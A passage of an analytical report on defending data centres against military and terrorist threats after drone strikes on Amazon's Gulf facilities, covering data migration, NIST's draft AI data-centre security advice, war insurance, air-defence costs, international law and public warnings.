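HiveWatch told Semafor that other technology firms were adding protection around the world, including in the United States. HiveWatch sells security-monitoring software, so it profits when companies fear attacks, although its chief executive, Ryan Schonfeld, admitted that "there's only so much physical security you can add to stop a rocket". The added protection outside the Gulf is harder to justify from what the companies knew in April, because Iran's record in the Gulf is weak evidence of a threat to an office in Seattle. A few extra guards might still pass the cost test if the companies feared that the news would inspire a local attacker.

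### Moving data and computing work

On 3 March, two days after the first strikes, Amazon strongly recommended that customers with work running in the Middle East move it elsewhere. Its advice, reproduced in w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026), was to start disaster-recovery plans, restore systems from backups stored in other regions, and direct traffic away from the damaged regions. Amazon suggested moving to the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific, depending on how much delay a customer could tolerate and where the law allowed its data to be stored. In a later statement about Bahrain, Amazon said that many customers were already running their systems from other parts of the world.

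This was good advice for customers with a backup in another region, but those whose only copies were in the damaged buildings could not follow it. Many probably thought Amazon's three Emirati zones made them safe. Separate zones work well against a problem like a broken transformer, which affects only one zone. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the usual safeguards failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

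Copying data abroad is therefore worth doing at a much lower probability of attack than moving the whole service. CIO Dive reported that Gartner, a research company, advised its clients in March to make backups and to move critical systems out of the region if those systems could run elsewhere.

There may be little time before fighting resumes. La Nouvelle Tribune's *IA : l'Iran promet des surprises aux USA en cas de reprise* (2026) cites CNN's report that American forces could begin major operations within 96 hours of an order from Donald Trump. Such an order would probably meet the condition in Rezaei's threat. A connection of 10 gigabits per second can carry about 430 terabytes in 96 hours, so a customer with a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of data would need more than nine days to transfer it. The customer would also be unlikely to be told when the 96 hours had started.

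But Rezaei had made a similar threat in mid-October, about six weeks before the CNN interview. Customers who began copying their data then had plenty of time. The lesson for operators is to treat a conditional threat as the start of the warning period, rather than wait for signs that its condition is about to be met.

Moving work abroad has legal limits too. RUSI asks whether national laws are flexible enough to let critical services run in another country, and whether the host country is ready for foreign services to depend on its data centres. If a bank learns only on the day of an attack that it may not export customer records, it will be too late to change the law. An interrupted AI training run is also much harder to move than a payment system, because it requires finding tens of thousands of spare AI chips.

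### What NIST's draft covers

In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency that writes technical standards, published draft advice on securing AI data centres. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) covers only the computing environment, meaning how people and programs get access to the machines, run work on them and store data. It leaves the fence, buildings, power, cooling and staff to a related project.

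The draft would therefore have done very little to protect Amazon from drones. It is more useful against threats to steal a model or tamper with its training. According to the law-firm summary published by Mondaq (2026), the draft recommends giving people and programs no more access than they need, checking them continuously, tracking where training data comes from, and having a person approve critical steps such as putting a model into service. An operator can't search its training data for sabotage quickly, so it has to do most of this work before any threat.

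The draft also shows that protecting AI training against physical attack can make it more vulnerable to cyberattack. Companies can train one model across several data centres, which limits the damage if a missile hits one of them. But the sites then have to exchange data over public high-speed networks, where attackers can intercept or alter it. An operator in Abu Dhabi may reasonably accept that risk, while one in Iowa, where missiles are not a concern, may not.

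The advice is voluntary. Mondaq points out that earlier NIST publications became conditions of government contracts, so companies may eventually have to follow it. Comments on the draft closed on 25 September.

### What Gulf operators and insurers did

Fences, cameras and locked doors keep out people on foot. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that data centres have chillers and generators in the open, and that destroying some of the chillers can shut down a site even if the computers are not hit.

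The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that Emirati authorities are revising their plans for the five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that includes Stargate UAE. They had planned a single site of 26 square kilometres but will now probably spread most of the campus across the country. They are considering underground buildings, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The new plans include interceptors and jamming equipment, and probably blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. The first phase will probably continue where it is, with some added protection.

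All of this comes from anonymous sources, but there were six of them, including an American official and a Western diplomat. Their accounts give much better support to Larry Johnson's earlier remark that Abu Dhabi was reportedly splitting up the campus. Two people also said that the location Iran showed in its April video, near an air base that hosts American troops, was not publicly known. If they are right, the video was some evidence of Iranian reconnaissance.

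Investors have been more cautious than governments. The chief executive of Pure Data Centre Group said his company had paused investment decisions in the Middle East, according to The Next Web. A pause is sensible when waiting costs little and the next few months may show whether the war will resume.

According to Hoffman (2026), *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*, insurers raised the price of $100 million of cover against war and terrorism from $250,000 a year before the fighting to $5 million by 2 April. The most cover a data-centre developer could buy for one property fell from $3 billion to about $100 million, which is a third of one per cent of the value of a $30 billion campus.

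The prices give a rough idea of how insurers judged the danger. An owner would break even on average under the new policy if the chance of a full claim were 5 per cent a year, compared with 0.25 per cent before the war. The insurers' estimate was probably below 5 per cent, because they also charge for expenses, profit and the risk that many clients will claim at once. Cover was also so scarce that they could charge whatever desperate owners would pay.

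Owners who had bought policies before the war kept the old prices. Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon estimated that global insurers had $50 billion of such cover in force in the Middle East. Ordinary property insurance helps less because it usually excludes war. The law firm Bracewell (2026) says that owners in Gulf states that are not parties to the war may have a credible argument against the exclusion, but a company can't count on winning a lawsuit to pay for its repairs.

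Insurance also doesn't prevent damage, so it can't replace backups or stronger buildings. Insurers may encourage these protections by charging less to owners who have them.

### Two models for defending data centres

Soliman describes two ways for Gulf states to protect data centres from air attack. They could give each large cluster its own air defences, or have data centres rely on national defences, as hospitals and power grids do. He thinks the national approach could cost more, because a country is harder to defend than a single point, and could be riskier if the system lets too many attacks through.

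Whether air defences are worth buying depends heavily on the size of the site. Suppose, with invented figures, that they cost $500 million and halve the damage from an attack that would otherwise destroy a tenth of the site. At a one-gigawatt campus worth $30 billion, an attack would cause a $3 billion loss, so the defences are worth buying if the chance of an attack over their lifetime exceeds 500 / (0.5 × 3,000), or about 33 per cent. A 5 per cent chance each year passes that threshold within ten years, when the chance of at least one attack reaches about 40 per cent. A 50-megawatt site built at the same price per megawatt would lose only $150 million. The defences would save $75 million of that, too little to justify buying them even if an attack were certain.

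Dedicated defences also fit badly with the plan to spread out the Emirati campus, because each site would need its own set. The national model suits scattered sites better, and Gulf governments have to pay for national air defence anyway, so the extra cost of including data centres may be smaller than Soliman suggests. However, data centres would compete with cities and air bases for interceptors, and would probably lose out when stocks were low. The most plausible arrangement combines dedicated defences for the few largest campuses with national cover, strong buildings and backups abroad for everything else. Soliman himself says the two models can be combined.

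Governments would need to know which critical services depend on which data centres, but RUSI says most states have no detailed picture of this. Without one, they can't estimate *L*, and may end up defending the most expensive building instead of the one hospitals depend on. RUSI also leaves open whether governments should require physical protection at foreign-owned sites and what the companies should do in return. A company that pays only for its own losses will tend to buy too little protection for everyone who depends on it.

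### Warnings, arrests, sanctions and force

A government that learns of a danger can warn the operator privately, which avoids public alarm, protects the source and denies attention to the person making the threat. But an operator that hears only "take extra care this week" can't tell whether to add a guard or evacuate the building. The most useful private warning gives the likely method of attack, the period of danger and a rough probability, even if it leaves out how the government knows.

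Public replies can change what the threatener will do. An official who wants to look tough can easily promise retaliation and dare the threatener to go ahead in the same speech, but the two have opposite effects. In the earlier decision rule, a clear promise to retaliate raises *c*, the cost of attacking. The dare raises *a*, the threatener's penalty for backing down, which makes an attack more likely.

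Arrests work best against people within reach, such as the two brothers accused of running Anonymous Sudan, but no police force can arrest the IRGC's commanders in Tehran. Sanctions can affect people whom police can't reach, but a government already under heavy sanctions has less to lose from another round. Iran had been under an American naval blockade for five months when Rezaei gave his interview, according to Știrile ProTV. Offering to lift some of that pressure might discourage an attack more than threatening to add to it.

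A government may also be tempted to destroy the missiles or drones before they are launched. With Rezaei's threat, an American raid to protect the data centres would be largely self-defeating, because it would meet his condition for carrying it out. A raid would make sense only if it destroyed most of the weapons that could reach the data centres, or if Iran were already about to launch.

### Why a threat does not settle a claim of self-defence

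Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. A government can break this rule even if it is bluffing. Lawyers usually judge a threat by whether carrying it out would be lawful, so a state may threaten to fight back against an invader. Iran could present Rezaei's warning as a threat of that kind, but it would have more trouble justifying attacks on commercial buildings in countries that had not attacked it.

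But an unlawful threat doesn't automatically allow the target to use force. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments say this also covers an attack that is about to happen, though they disagree about how close it must be, and other governments dispute this reading. A statement on television is at most one piece of evidence that an attack is imminent. Orders to launch, weapons moving into position and the absence of any other way to stop the attack would matter much more.

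An analyst's probability doesn't settle the legal question either. The earlier estimate of a 75 per cent chance that Iran would hit a Gulf data centre applied only if a sustained American bombing campaign resumed. Before that, there might be no attack. The Emirates and Bahrain would have a stronger case if they relied on the attacks they had already suffered, though they would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate. The Charter's rule covers states, so the police would deal with a lone man who threatens a data centre.

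RUSI explains that even in a lawful war, a state may attack a data centre with both military and civilian users only if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker will rarely know enough to judge this, because cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where each customer's work runs. The work can also move to another building before a missile arrives.

### What officials should tell the public

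On 1 March Amazon said on its status page that "objects" had struck one of its Emirati data centres, "creating sparks and fire", 404 Media reported. About a day and a half after the impact, the company said that drones had hit two of its buildings there and warned that recovery would take a long time. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) describes this change in Amazon's account.

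Amazon's customers needed to know what had hit the building because it makes sense to wait for the power to return after an electrical fire, but to move at once after a drone strike, since more drones may follow. Amazon may not have known the cause at first, and guessing wrongly during a war could have been harmful. It could still have said early on that it had not ruled out an attack and that customers with backups elsewhere should get them ready.

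False reassurance is harder to correct than silence. Dubai's media office called the Oracle report "fake news" a day before confirming some damage, which gave people a reason to doubt its next denial. G42, which leads the Abu Dhabi campus project, was more careful, telling reporters that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review for security. Both statements could be true even if most of the campus was about to move, so an investor would have learned very little from them.

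Raising an alarm can also do harm. On 2 March Mora Namdar, the American official responsible for consular affairs, told Americans across the Middle East on X to "DEPART NOW" by commercial transport. Bloomberg Government's *US Sows Confusion Urging Citizens to Flee Mideast Over War* (2026) describes people struggling to find out whether this was formal policy, and employees in Dubai contacting their companies to ask. The warning was reasonable, since missiles and drones were flying across the Gulf, but a link to a formal notice listing the countries and the routes still open would have prevented much of the confusion.

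The IRGC's message to the 18 companies gave a time, named the employers and told people nearby how far away to go. Officials may not want to repeat an enemy's instructions, since a mass departure would make the threat look successful. But if they say nothing, frightened employees have only the enemy's advice to follow. It is better for officials to publish their own advice and say whether they agree that people should leave.

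A useful public statement about a threat covers what the speaker threatened, what the authorities have confirmed, what they still don't know, what people should do, and when the next update will come. It should also include any condition attached to the threat. People in Abu Dhabi need to know that Rezaei's threat depends on a decision in Washington, so they know which news to watch.

Officials should withhold anything that would help an attacker, such as which generators are essential to a site. They may also withhold one detail of the threat, such as its mention of a broken camera over the north gate, so that police can take a later message more seriously if it includes that detail.
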